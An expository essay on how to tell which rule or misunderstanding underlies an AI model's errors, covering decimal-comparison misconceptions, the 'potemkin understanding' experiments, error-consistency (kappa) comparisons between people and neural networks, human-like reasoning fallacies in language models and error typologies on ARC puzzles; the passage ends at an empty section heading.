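A stable error that extends to similar questions may have several explanations. Suppose a model outputs that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and gives the same answer when an observer rewords the question or swaps the order of the numbers. The model might be treating the digits after the point as whole numbers, and 11 is larger than 9. Or it might be treating the longer number as the larger. Asking about 6.35 and 6.8 won't distinguish between these explanations, because both rules pick 6.35.

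Asking whether 9.08 or 9.9 is larger does help. The first rule reads the digits after the point as the whole numbers 8 and 9, so it gives 9.9, which is correct. The second rule gives 9.08, because it is longer. Either answer from the model therefore favours one explanation over the other.

To find such questions, the observer writes each explanation as a procedure exact enough to apply mechanically, applies both to many questions, and keeps the ones where they disagree. The observer can narrow the search in this case, because a whole number with more digits is always larger unless it begins with a zero. When two decimals differ in length, the rules can therefore disagree only if a zero follows the point in the longer one. Questions chosen at random seldom meet this condition. If one number has a single digit from 1 to 9 after the point and the other has two random digits, the rules give different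 answers for only 45 of the 900 possible pairs (5%). A set of twenty random pairs would include none of these more than a third of the time.

Bayes' theorem shows how strongly each answer supports one rule over the other. Suppose the model follows its rule nine times in ten. Each answer to a separating question then multiplies the odds by nine in favour of the rule it fits. If three of four such answers fit the whole-number rule and one fits the length rule, the odds go from even to 81 to 1 in favour of the whole-number rule. But guessing would explain the four answers almost as well. The whole-number rule gives this sequence of answers a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1, or 7.3%, and guessing gives it 0.5⁴, or 6.3%. Because each question has only two possible answers, the observer needs to ask more questions to rule out guessing. Pairs like 6.35 and 6.8 are useful for this because both rules predict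 a wrong answer, while guessing would be right half the time.

### Children's rules for comparing decimals

The University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers* describes several ways of thinking that lead children to think 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Some children treat the digits after the point as a whole number, and others just pick the longer decimal. "Column overflow" thinkers squeeze all the digits into one column, so they read 9.11 as nine and 11 tenths, and 9.012 as nine and 12 hundredths. "Zero makes small" thinkers use the whole-number rule but also know that a zero right after the point makes a number smaller. "Reverse" thinkers believe the columns after the point are tens, hundreds and thousands, often because they haven't heard the "th" in "tenths".

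| Rule | 9.11 or 9.9 | 9.08 or 9.9 | 9.012 or 9.9 | 9.35 or 9.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.42 |
| Whole number | 9.11 | 9.9 | 9.012 | 9.42 |
| Length | 9.11 | 9.08 | 9.012 | no prediction |
| Column overflow | 9.11 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.42 |
| Zero makes small | 9.11 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.42 |
| Reverse | 9.11 | 9.08 | 9.012 | 9.35 |

So if a model picks 9.9 over 9.08, the observer should not yet conclude that it uses the whole-number rule, because column overflow and zero-makes-small also fit. The third pair separates the whole-number rule from the other two, but no pair in the table separates those two from each other. According to the University of Melbourne, children with these two ways of thinking order decimals identically, and a teacher can tell them apart only by talking to them. An observer could also change the task, for example by asking the model to write 0.12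 as a fraction. A column-overflow thinker should answer 12 tenths, while a zero-makes-small thinker may not know that decimals are fractions.

A language model may also make the error because it reads the numbers as software versions, a reason few children share. Version 9.11 comes after version 9.9, so this reading orders every pair in the table exactly as the whole-number rule does. To tell the two apart, the observer has to vary the context instead. If the error disappears when the question is about 9.11 metres and 9.9 metres, the version reading becomes more likely, because a model using the whole-number rule should still make the error.

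A correct answer can hide a misunderstanding too. Some children reason that tenths are larger than hundredths, so any number of tenths must be larger than any number of hundredths. They correctly say that 9.9 is larger than 9.11, but they also wrongly say that 9.5 is larger than 9.75.

Steinle and Stacey (2003), in *Exploring the right, probing questions to uncover decimal misconceptions*, analysed 3,531 tests in which Australian pupils in grades 5 to 10 circled the larger number in each of 24 pairs. They sorted the pairs into six types, so that a pupil who consistently applies any one rule should get all the pairs of a type right or all of them wrong. In effect, this replaces the smoothness assumption with a separate version for each misunderstanding, in which two questions count as similar if each known rule gets both right or both wrong. To allow for slips, they accepted one exception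 per type. Of the 2,331 tests with at least one error, they classed 428 as whole-number thinking. If pupils had guessed on all 2,331, only about two tests would have fitted that pattern.

Even this careful test doesn't separate some rules. Steinle and Stacey's whole-number category includes both children who compare the digits after the point as whole numbers and children who pick the longer decimal, and none of the 24 pairs tells them apart. Both rules pick 4.08 over 4.7, for example, despite the zero after the point, because 08 has more digits than 7 and 8 is greater than 7. Steinle and Stacey's appendix gives a pair that would separate the rules, 0.53 and 0.006.

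Another of the 24 pairs failed for a different reason. Pupils who usually think shorter decimals are larger should choose 0.5 over 0.75, yet 24% of one such group chose correctly, compared with 2% to 4% on the other pairs of the same type. Steinle and Stacey suggest that these pupils recognised a half and three quarters, and recommend not using the pair for this purpose. Familiarity could easily affect a language model's answers too, since it may have been trained many times on a well-known question and its answer, so obscure numbers are safer.

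A system may also follow more than one rule at once. *Identifying distinct sources of whole number interference in children's decimal comparison* measured the effects of length and of whole-number size separately in 178 American pupils. One of the two largest groups of pupils had a strong whole-number bias, and the other performed well. Length misled the two groups to different extents, but whole-number size misled them to a similar extent. A pupil can evidently overcome one source of the error and keep the other, so an observer choosing between two rules should allow for the possibility that a model uses both.

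Teachers also know how common each misunderstanding is. *Prevalence and Persistence of Misconceptions*, a University of Melbourne study of 3,204 pupils, reports that the share who think longer decimals are larger was 74% in Year 4 and 5% in Year 10. A teacher can use these figures as prior probabilities for a given child. Nobody has such figures for language models, and a new model could have a different mix of rules from its predecessor.

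The list of human misunderstandings is short but incomplete. *Changes with Age in Students' Misconceptions of Decimal Numbers*, Steinle's thesis, sorts pupils' answers into 12 ways of thinking. In the 2003 analysis, 528 tests (15%) fitted none of the known patterns. Steinle and Stacey also estimate that perhaps 4% of all the pupils tested could handle only two decimal places and chose the longer number whenever that wasn't enough. These pupils looked like experts because their method happened to give the right answers on the test's pairs.

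### Keystone sets and potemkins

A theory of when a short test is enough to show understanding comes from Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start with X, the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of it. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns 1 to each piece of text that it counts as valid and 0 to each that it doesn't:

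f : X → {0, 1}

One interpretation of the concept, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations people can have, and every member other than f* is a misunderstanding. F_l is the corresponding set for language models.

A keystone set S is a smallest set of texts such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f* itself. Anyone who judges every text in S correctly has therefore understood the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with f* on all of S but disagrees with it on other texts, each of which is called a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly hid the lack of real buildings.

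Mancoridis and colleagues illustrate this with the haiku, a poem whose three lines have five, seven and five syllables. A person who wrongly believes that the pattern is 5-8-5 will write haiku that are all wrong in the same way. As an example of a keystone set, suppose that people have only one other misunderstanding, that any three lines with 17 syllables in total make a haiku. Suppose also that a model accepts any poem whose first and last lines have five syllables, whatever the length of the middle line.

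| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 6-6-5 poem | 5-9-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f*) | valid | not valid | not valid |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | not valid | not valid | not valid |
| Person who counts 17 syllables in all | valid | valid | not valid |
| Model that ignores the middle line | valid | not valid | valid |

The first two poems form a keystone set. The first catches people who believe in 5-8-5 and the second catches people who only count the total. The model judges both correctly and then accepts the 5-9-5 poem, which is a potemkin. Tests that work well on people leave out questions that people never get wrong, so a teacher would have no reason to include that poem, which every person in the example judges correctly.

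Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystone sets are a valid test of models if F_l = F_h. The weaker condition that F_l is contained in F_h is enough. Suppose a model's interpretation f agrees with f* on all of a keystone set S. If F_l is contained in F_h, then f is an interpretation that a person could have, so by the definition of a keystone set it must be f*. The test is therefore valid even if models are capable of only some human misunderstandings, as long as they have no others.

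Mancoridis and colleagues go further in their abstract, saying that human tests are valid for models *only* if models misunderstand concepts as people do. They don't prove this, and it is false in the framework they define. Suppose the only misunderstanding open to a model is that a haiku has four lines. No person in the example believes this, but a model that does will reject the 5-7-5 poem and fail the test, so the test is still valid. A keystone set S is valid for models whenever every wrong interpretation in F_l disagrees with f* somewhere in S. Strange misunderstandings invalidate a test only if they are potemkins, which the experiments set out to measure.

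The framework also assumes that a model has a single interpretation f, which it applies whether it is defining a haiku, judging one or writing one. If its judgements depend on the task, it may not have a single f.

### Defining a concept and using it

In their first experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts, made up of 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. They judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to use the concept in three kinds of task.

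In classification, the model decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. The examples of biases were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists. In generation, the model produced an instance that met additional requirements, such as a piece about friendship that contained dialogue and the word "gravity". In editing, it changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept.

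The potemkin rate is based on the share of these questions that a model got wrong. For classification, where guessing would be right half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers, so that 1 corresponds to guessing. The overall classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27% of the questions wrong. They didn't double the rates for generation and editing, so 0.40 does mean 40% wrong. (The conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues prints 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but its figures for the individual models average 0.55.)

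| Model | Classification (doubled) | Generation | Editing | Incoherence (doubled) | Automated rate (doubled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
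| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then had to supply the last word of a line that should have rhymed with "out", and wrote "soft". When asked separately whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

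The overall rates average over large differences between subjects. In generation, the models failed about 71% of the time in game theory, 40% in literary techniques and 16% in psychological biases. Two models failed all their game theory tasks. But some of those tasks were hard, such as constructing a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (ones where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse), sometimes with no repeated payoffs. A student who could define Pareto optimality correctly might still need several attempts. These failures may come from incidental demands, such as keeping track of 18 payoffs, rather than from misunderstanding the concept. The rates for a single model in a single subject are also imprecise, because each model gave only one generation answer per concept.

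### Incoherence

A model that defines a concept correctly and then misuses it might have a consistent but wrong idea of the concept, or no consistent idea. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five instances and five non-instances of each concept, then asked the same model, in a separate query, whether each one was an instance. A model that consistently treated haiku as 5-8-5 poems would write them that way and then accept them, so it would be wrong every time but never contradict itself. The incoherence score is twice the share of contradictions, so a score of 1 means the model's answers agree no more often than chance. A model that answered yes to every question would also score 1, because half of the requests were for non-instances.

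GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases and o3-mini in 1.5%. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that both misunderstanding and incoherence underlie the potemkins. Their conclusion may be right for GPT-4o, but incoherence can't be the main explanation for DeepSeek-R1's errors, because it contradicted itself only 2% of the time and still failed about half of the editing tasks. Those errors are more likely to come from consistent misunderstandings, difficult tasks or debatable marking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, had the second-highest incoherence score but the lowest potemkin rates in generation and editing.

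The second experiment used no human markers. Mancoridis and colleagues gave each model questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Whenever a model answered one correctly, they asked it to write five more questions on the same concept and answer them. They also asked it to produce a version of each answer with a subtle mistake. In separate queries, the model then graded the original and altered answers, and any grade that differed from the expected one counted as a potemkin. The overall potemkin rate was 0.62, which is twice the share of unexpected grades, so about 31% of the grades were unexpected.

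In one case, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote a new one in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly said that the two people would be third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter whether the answer or the grade is wrong, since either error reveals a misunderstanding. They regard the measured rate of misunderstandings as a lower bound, because a model can also grade its own wrong answer as correct.

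The argument works only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept, and some probably don't. The grading instructions required all of an answer's reasoning to be completely correct, so an arithmetic slip would count as misunderstanding the concept. A model asked to add a subtle mistake might fail to add one and then correctly grade the unchanged answer as right, which also counts as a potemkin. It might also understand the concept and still miss a subtle mistake. A model that understood every concept but misgraded 15% of answers for reasons like these would have a rate of 0.30. The 0.62 rate is therefore good evidence that these models often disagreed with themselves, but weaker evidence of how many concepts they misunderstood.

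### Objections and replies

The most serious gap is that nobody gave the same questions to people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them, so a correct definition isn't a keystone even for people. (The post also halves the generation and editing rates, which were never doubled, and so makes those results look twice as good as they were.)

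Research on people supports the objection. Steinle and Stacey's apparent experts could order most decimals without understanding them, and the University of Melbourne describes well-taught children who follow a correct rule that they don't understand. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites clinical research on people who correctly identify what someone else believes but don't use it to predict how that person will behave. Since people also show a gap between knowing and applying, finding one in models doesn't show that models understand concepts in a way that no person could. The size of the gap might show it, but only if compared with the human rate, which nobody has measured. The LessWrong author, though critical of the study, doubts that people would get 20% to 30% of such questions wrong. That guess may be too generous to people in the case of the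 Reddit posts, where the correct answer was itself a majority opinion.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They addressed the concern that the tasks might also be too hard for people by giving examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. GPT-4o's attempt to rhyme "soft" with "out" is a convincing example. The examples show that such mistakes occur, but because the researchers selected them for that purpose, we can't tell from them what share of the 40% such mistakes make up.

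They used a simulation to answer the concern that one definition is too small a keystone. They required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it could correctly classify ten more. Adding examples to the keystone improved the results only modestly. This reply is better because it suggests that a longer test of the same kind would still have missed potemkins. However, ten out of ten is a strict standard. A model that classified 95% of examples correctly, with random errors, would meet it only 60% of the time.

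Another problem is that the seven models in the first experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, before several generations of improvement. Academic work often tests older models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compared the models in 12,668 evaluations with the best available at the time of each evaluation, and found that the median evaluation tested a model almost a full generation behind.

The nearest thing to a rerun comes from Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. They didn't repeat the potemkin benchmark, but they applied a larger set of self-consistency tests to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 491 concepts. In each test, a model produces something with a given property and then judges whether it has that property. They adjusted the rate of agreement, C, for the rate p that chance alone would produce:

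C_adj = (C − p) / (1 − p)

A score of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When p is one half, 1 − C_adj equals 2(1 − C), which is the doubled scale of the earlier study, so the results are roughly comparable. Two of the tests closely resemble the incoherence measure. The ten models averaged 0.89 when judging examples they had written and 0.67 when judging non-examples. On the earlier scale, these are incoherence scores of 0.11 and 0.33, which average 0.22, the same as the overall figure for the nine models of 2025. GPT-5.2 scores about 0.23 and Claude Opus 4.5 about 0.18. The match is partly luck, since the concepts and most of the models differ, but these scores show no sign that inconsistency had disappeared from models released in late 2025.

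Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared the models' consistency with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for medical knowledge, perhaps because they are sometimes consistently wrong. This result is tentative because the study included only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it.

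The potemkin experiments show that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use a concept. They don't establish that models misunderstand concepts in ways people never do, because the only evidence for that is a set of selected examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the more moderate conclusion that models' understanding is real but uneven and tied to the statistics of their training data.

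### Rules that agree on every question asked

Separating questions can eliminate explanations, but they can't narrow them to one. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions about a concept and an observer asks 24 of them. Even if the model answers all 24 as a certain rule predicts, 2⁹⁷⁶ functions fit those answers, one for every way of answering the rest. An observer studying a person can dismiss nearly all of these functions because they lie outside F_h, but an observer studying a model has to dismiss them on other grounds, such as simplicity or what training is likely to have produced.

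Asking all 1,000 questions would determine f but not how the model computes it, just as no comparison of decimals can distinguish column-overflow thinkers from zero-makes-small thinkers. Philosophers use the term underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one theory. A new kind of question sometimes resolves it. Researchers at the University of Melbourne describe two groups of children who choose shorter decimals, one because they treat decimals like fractions such as 1/12 and the other because they treat them like negative numbers. The original test couldn't separate the groups, so the researchers wrote a new one that asked children to compare decimals with zero.

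The model may not have a single rule. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that neural networks often understand a subject in fragments, each reliable in its own area, instead of through a few general principles. He draws on simpler networks and leaves language models for separate treatment. If language models are similar, an observer who infers a general rule from one area may be describing a fragment that stops applying just beyond the questions asked.

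Mancoridis and Hitzig document models that score almost the same on benchmarks but diverge when the questions change. In one of their tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that the correct answer is a new option, "none of the above", and then answers the rewritten question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. The scores are imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.15, but the difference between them is more than twice its own standard error.

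Two rules for answering multiple-choice questions would lead to such a divergence. One is to work out the answer and then look for it among the options. The other is to compare the options and pick the most plausible. Both succeed on ordinary questions, where the most plausible option is usually right. When the right answer is missing, the first rule leads to "none of the above" and the second to the best of the wrong options. Mancoridis and Hitzig didn't test whether these rules explain the scores, and a simpler explanation is possible. Each model answered only questions it had changed itself, so GPT-5.2 may have left a correct option in some of its questions and then chosen it. To test these explanations, an observer could give both models the same questions, changed by a person, and then ask them again without options.

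## Measuring whether a machine errs as people do

Catalogues of human misunderstandings, and the short tests based on them, would be much more useful for models if models erred as people do. A model and a person can get similar scores without making the same errors. Two observers who each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly may have missed the same 20 questions or two entirely different sets of 20.

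Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to compare people with neural networks that classify images. It measures how much more often two observers err on the same items than would be expected from their accuracies alone. It adapts Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between two raters.

### Calculating error consistency

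Suppose a person answers 80% of 100 questions correctly and a model answers 90% correctly. They agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong, whatever the wrong answers are. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is therefore

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74

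Suppose they actually agree on 80 questions. Kappa shows how far this takes them from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.23

| Result | Questions observed | Questions expected if errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75 | 72 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 2 |
| Only the person wrong | 15 | 18 |
| Only the model wrong | 5 | 8 |

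A kappa of 0 means the observers share no more errors than chance would produce, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets the values in between in terms of copying. If two observers are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.3 would result if one copied the other's results, right or wrong, on 30% of the questions and answered independently on the rest. If their accuracies differ, the share of questions copied depends on who copies. In the example, it is 19% if the model copies from the person and 33% if the person copies from the model.

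Unequal accuracies also limit how high kappa can go. The model made only ten errors, so it can share at most ten of the person's twenty. If it shared all ten, they would agree on 90 questions and kappa would be 0.62. In general, agreement can't exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. If only one observer errs, kappa is 0. A low kappa between a person and a much stronger model may therefore be due only to the difference in accuracy.

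Kappa is also imprecise when errors are few. One more shared error would have raised the kappa in the example to 0.31, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.15. A standard approximation gives a 95% range from about 0 to 0.46. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the range would be 0.16 to 0.30. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 questions and an accuracy of around 75%, and certainly no more than 90%. They calculate the range by bootstrapping. They draw questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculate kappa, doing this thousands of times to see how much it varies.

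### Pictures that separate shape from texture

Geirhos and colleagues used existing data in which ten people had sorted unusual images into 16 categories, such as cars, dogs and chairs, after seeing each for a fifth of a second. They gave the same images to 16 standard convolutional networks, which are neural networks that analyze an image by combining small local patterns. The images were 160 silhouettes, 160 line drawings and 1,280 "cue conflict" images, which combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

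On the cue conflict images, the average kappa between two people was 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, even though CORnet-S was designed to resemble the primate visual system. The kappa between the two networks was 0.711. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies, while the networks use fairly similar ones.

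The conclusion may well be right, but kappa supports it less than it appears to. With shape counted as the correct answer, people averaged 78% on the cue conflict images and ResNet-50 scored 18%. At those accuracies, the kappa between a person of average accuracy and ResNet-50 could be at most 0.12. On the line drawings, where the accuracies were 87% and 14%, the limit was 0.05, so a result close to zero was unavoidable. The accuracies are better evidence of a difference in strategy, since a network that relies on texture will do badly when shape is the correct answer.

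The silhouettes allow a fairer comparison because people averaged 75% and ResNet-50 scored 54%, which puts the limit at about 0.55. The silhouettes were also the only images on which networks that did better on ordinary photographs agreed more with people.

Klein and colleagues later reanalysed a larger data set from 2021 covering 52 networks. People still agreed with one another more than with any network, so the main result held up. But the ranges were so wide that each network's overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking by how human their errors are. Another sample of images could have changed much of that ranking.

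### Increasingly distorted images

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used the same larger data set to ask whether the comparison changes as images get harder to recognise. A given amount of blur isn't obviously equivalent to any particular loss of contrast, so they put all the distortions on one scale according to how much they impair people. They converted each accuracy a to log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), and calculated

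Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u

where l_d and l_u are people's average log-odds on distorted and undistorted images, and s_u is the standard deviation on undistorted ones. The undistorted average was 2.14 (about 89% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that reduces accuracy to 70%, or log-odds of 0.85, therefore scores −4.6.

The images fell into four groups by score: about as easy as the originals, moderately hard, very hard, and so distorted that people could only guess. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of their comparison of models because errors made by guessing give no information about recognition.

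They also measured misclassification agreement, which is kappa calculated from the categories two observers chose for the images they both got wrong. The two measures can diverge. When images lost most of their contrast, people mostly recognised the same ones but seldom gave the same wrong answer for the others. With moderate distortions, people often chose the same wrong category, as if the damaged image contained what Xu and colleagues call a "false lead".

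The comparison covered 31 models of three types. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, were the most consistently similar to people. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, were less similar to people than convolutional networks on moderately hard images but more similar on very hard ones. Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another, although several approached the human level of misclassification agreement when the distortion was moderate.

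Scaling by human difficulty doesn't remove the effect of unequal accuracy. If a convolutional network fails almost completely on images that people can still partly recognise, its kappa with people has to be low. But these networks also had very low misclassification agreement on the hardest images, which unequal accuracy alone wouldn't cause. A ranking based on one level of distortion evidently doesn't carry over to another, so anyone claiming that a model errs as people do should specify how hard the images were.

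### Human fallacies in language models

People commit some reasoning errors so reliably that psychologists have theories to predict them. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether language models commit the errors predicted by the erotetic, or question-based, theory of reasoning. One of their examples has two premises:

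- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

In an earlier experiment, 60% of people accepted that Mary has an ace. That conclusion doesn't follow, because Sally could have a king even if the part about John is the true one. According to the theory, people treat the first premise as a question about which situation they are in. The king in the second premise looks like an answer, so they drop the alternative that doesn't mention a king.

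Richardson and colleagues used software to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy. They set the problems in unfamiliar contexts, such as an alchemist's notes on "cosmic dust", and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. The models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each model, they calculated the share of its logically incorrect answers that matched the theory's prediction.

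That share tended to be higher in stronger models, as ranked by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The rank correlation was a modest 0.360 (p = 0.0265), which accounts for about 13% of the variation in the models' order. Accuracy on these problems averaged 40.6% and had almost no correlation with Arena rating (0.004). *Humans in Humans Out* (2023), by Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, had earlier found a similar trend within OpenAI's GPT models.

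Part of the trend may come from how clearly the models state their conclusions. In all the generated problems, the predicted fallacious answer was a single definite conclusion, without any "or" in it. If weaker models more often give muddled or hedged conclusions, fewer of their errors will match the prediction, even if they are no less prone to the fallacy. The study also limited reasoning models to 2,400 tokens of thinking, and all the models it tested are now well out of date.

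The effect of premise order is more persuasive evidence. Order doesn't change what follows logically from the premises, but it often changes what people conclude, and hearing about Sally's king first can prevent the fallacy. Reversing the premises also significantly reduced fallacies in 27 of the 38 models.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, report the opposite trend. They gave 142 people and 46 models simple problems about everyday events. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People averaged 71% and often went wrong on problems like this one. Gemma-4-12b, the model whose results were most like people's, averaged 61%, and its performance correlated with theirs at 0.89 across 22 combinations of topic and question format. The frontier models GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87% and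 90%, but their responses were less like people's.

Richardson and colleagues measured what kinds of errors a model makes, while Studdiford and Lupyan measured whether the same problems are hard for models and people. As a model improves, it may stop making most human errors, while its few remaining errors become more humanlike.

### Other reasons for sharing errors

Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy. They aren't sufficient because different methods can produce the same output, as when the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort put a list into the same order. They are necessary only when the errors are systematic. Two pupils who use the same correct procedure and make only careless slips will have a kappa of about zero.

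Differences in difficulty between images can be enough to raise kappa well above zero. Suppose half the images in a test are clear and half are blurred, and two observers each recognise 95% of the clear ones and 55% of the blurred ones, with their errors independent within each group. Both score 75% overall, so their expected agreement is 62.5%. Their actual agreement is 90.5% on the clear images and 50.5% on the blurred ones, an average of 70.5%. This gives a kappa of 0.21. Calculating kappa separately for clear and blurred images would correctly give zero for both.

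*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, a 2026 study, tested people and models on computer code deliberately made hard to read. People's accuracy on each task correlated at 0.30 to 0.47 with that of four small reasoning models, including weak ones. This is probably because some code is harder for both people and models to follow.

Imitation is a more serious rival explanation for language models because they learn from human writing, which includes fallacies. Richardson and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have trained on more examples of people's faulty reasoning, or that training on human ratings may have made models reason more alike. They don't claim that models and people share an internal process.

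People can reason well about a probability problem yet judge someone else who reasons the same way to be incompetent and immoral. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a similar double standard in frontier models. Models might acquire it by learning from what people write and approve of. It is harder to explain by the difficulty of the problem or a shortage of computing power, since neither would obviously cause a model to disapprove of its own method in others.

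A model that imitates human errors may be reproducing a particular wrong answer it has seen, in which case the answer reveals little about how it reasons. Or it may have learned from many examples to drop alternatives as people do. It would then have something like the human procedure, and an observer would be right to attribute that procedure to it. New problems, such as a fallacy about cosmic dust, help to separate these possibilities because a model is unlikely to have seen them before.

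Vision-language models learn from what people write about images, so they could pick up human confusions along with the descriptions. Image classifiers have less opportunity to imitate human errors, because most of them learn from photographs with mostly correct labels. This may partly explain why vision-language models resembled people most in the study by Xu and colleagues, who couldn't separate the effects of a model's design from those of its training.

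Another weakness of kappa is that it doesn't measure whether two wrong answers are the same. The pupils who answered 352 − 168 with 216 and with 294 have different bugs, but both get problems wrong when borrowing is needed and right when it isn't, so their kappa would be 1 on a test with both kinds of problem. If one of the pupils were a language model, someone relying on kappa would conclude that it subtracts exactly as the other pupil does.

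### Comparing kinds of error

In 2026, *Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures* proposed a general typology of errors for any artificial or biological agent, arguing that coarse statistics such as error consistency can hide signs of how the agent processes information. It also recommended examining the agent's other behaviour, since errors alone may give a partial picture. The proposal is exploratory, and its value will depend on whether its categories predict errors nobody has seen yet.

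LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, applied a typology to thousands of actual errors. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small changes to a program for the correct rule, and the researchers kept the altered programs that reproduced the answer. Brown and Burton used the same method for subtraction bugs, but with a handwritten catalogue instead of a language model.

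In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. LeGris and colleagues call this attribute misselection, where someone performs the right operation but bases it on the wrong feature. It was the most common of their seven error categories both in people, at 45% of the errors they could reproduce, and in all four model configurations they tested, at 43% to 64%.

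They then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors using the altered programs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77 for the two configurations that were less accurate than people. They scored 0.57 to 0.63 for the two that were more accurate, which wasn't reliably better than guessing. But people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Their success rates across puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations. A model can evidently make the same kinds of error as people but on different puzzles, which would look like a lack of resemblance if measured by a single kappa.

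The typology is also uncertain. The method reproduced only about half of the human errors, and typically found two different programs for each. It assigned the correct category about 76% of the time when the researchers tested it on errors they had created. The classifiers used only crude features of the programs, so their failure to separate people from the best models doesn't show that the errors were the same.

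The same kind of error doesn't require the same representation, either. When GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models, used less reasoning, the programs that reproduced its errors were simpler. LeGris and colleagues suggest that both people and models settle for a rule that fits enough of the evidence instead of searching for one that fits all of it. Two systems could both do that while representing the grids quite differently.

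### When human-like errors are good evidence

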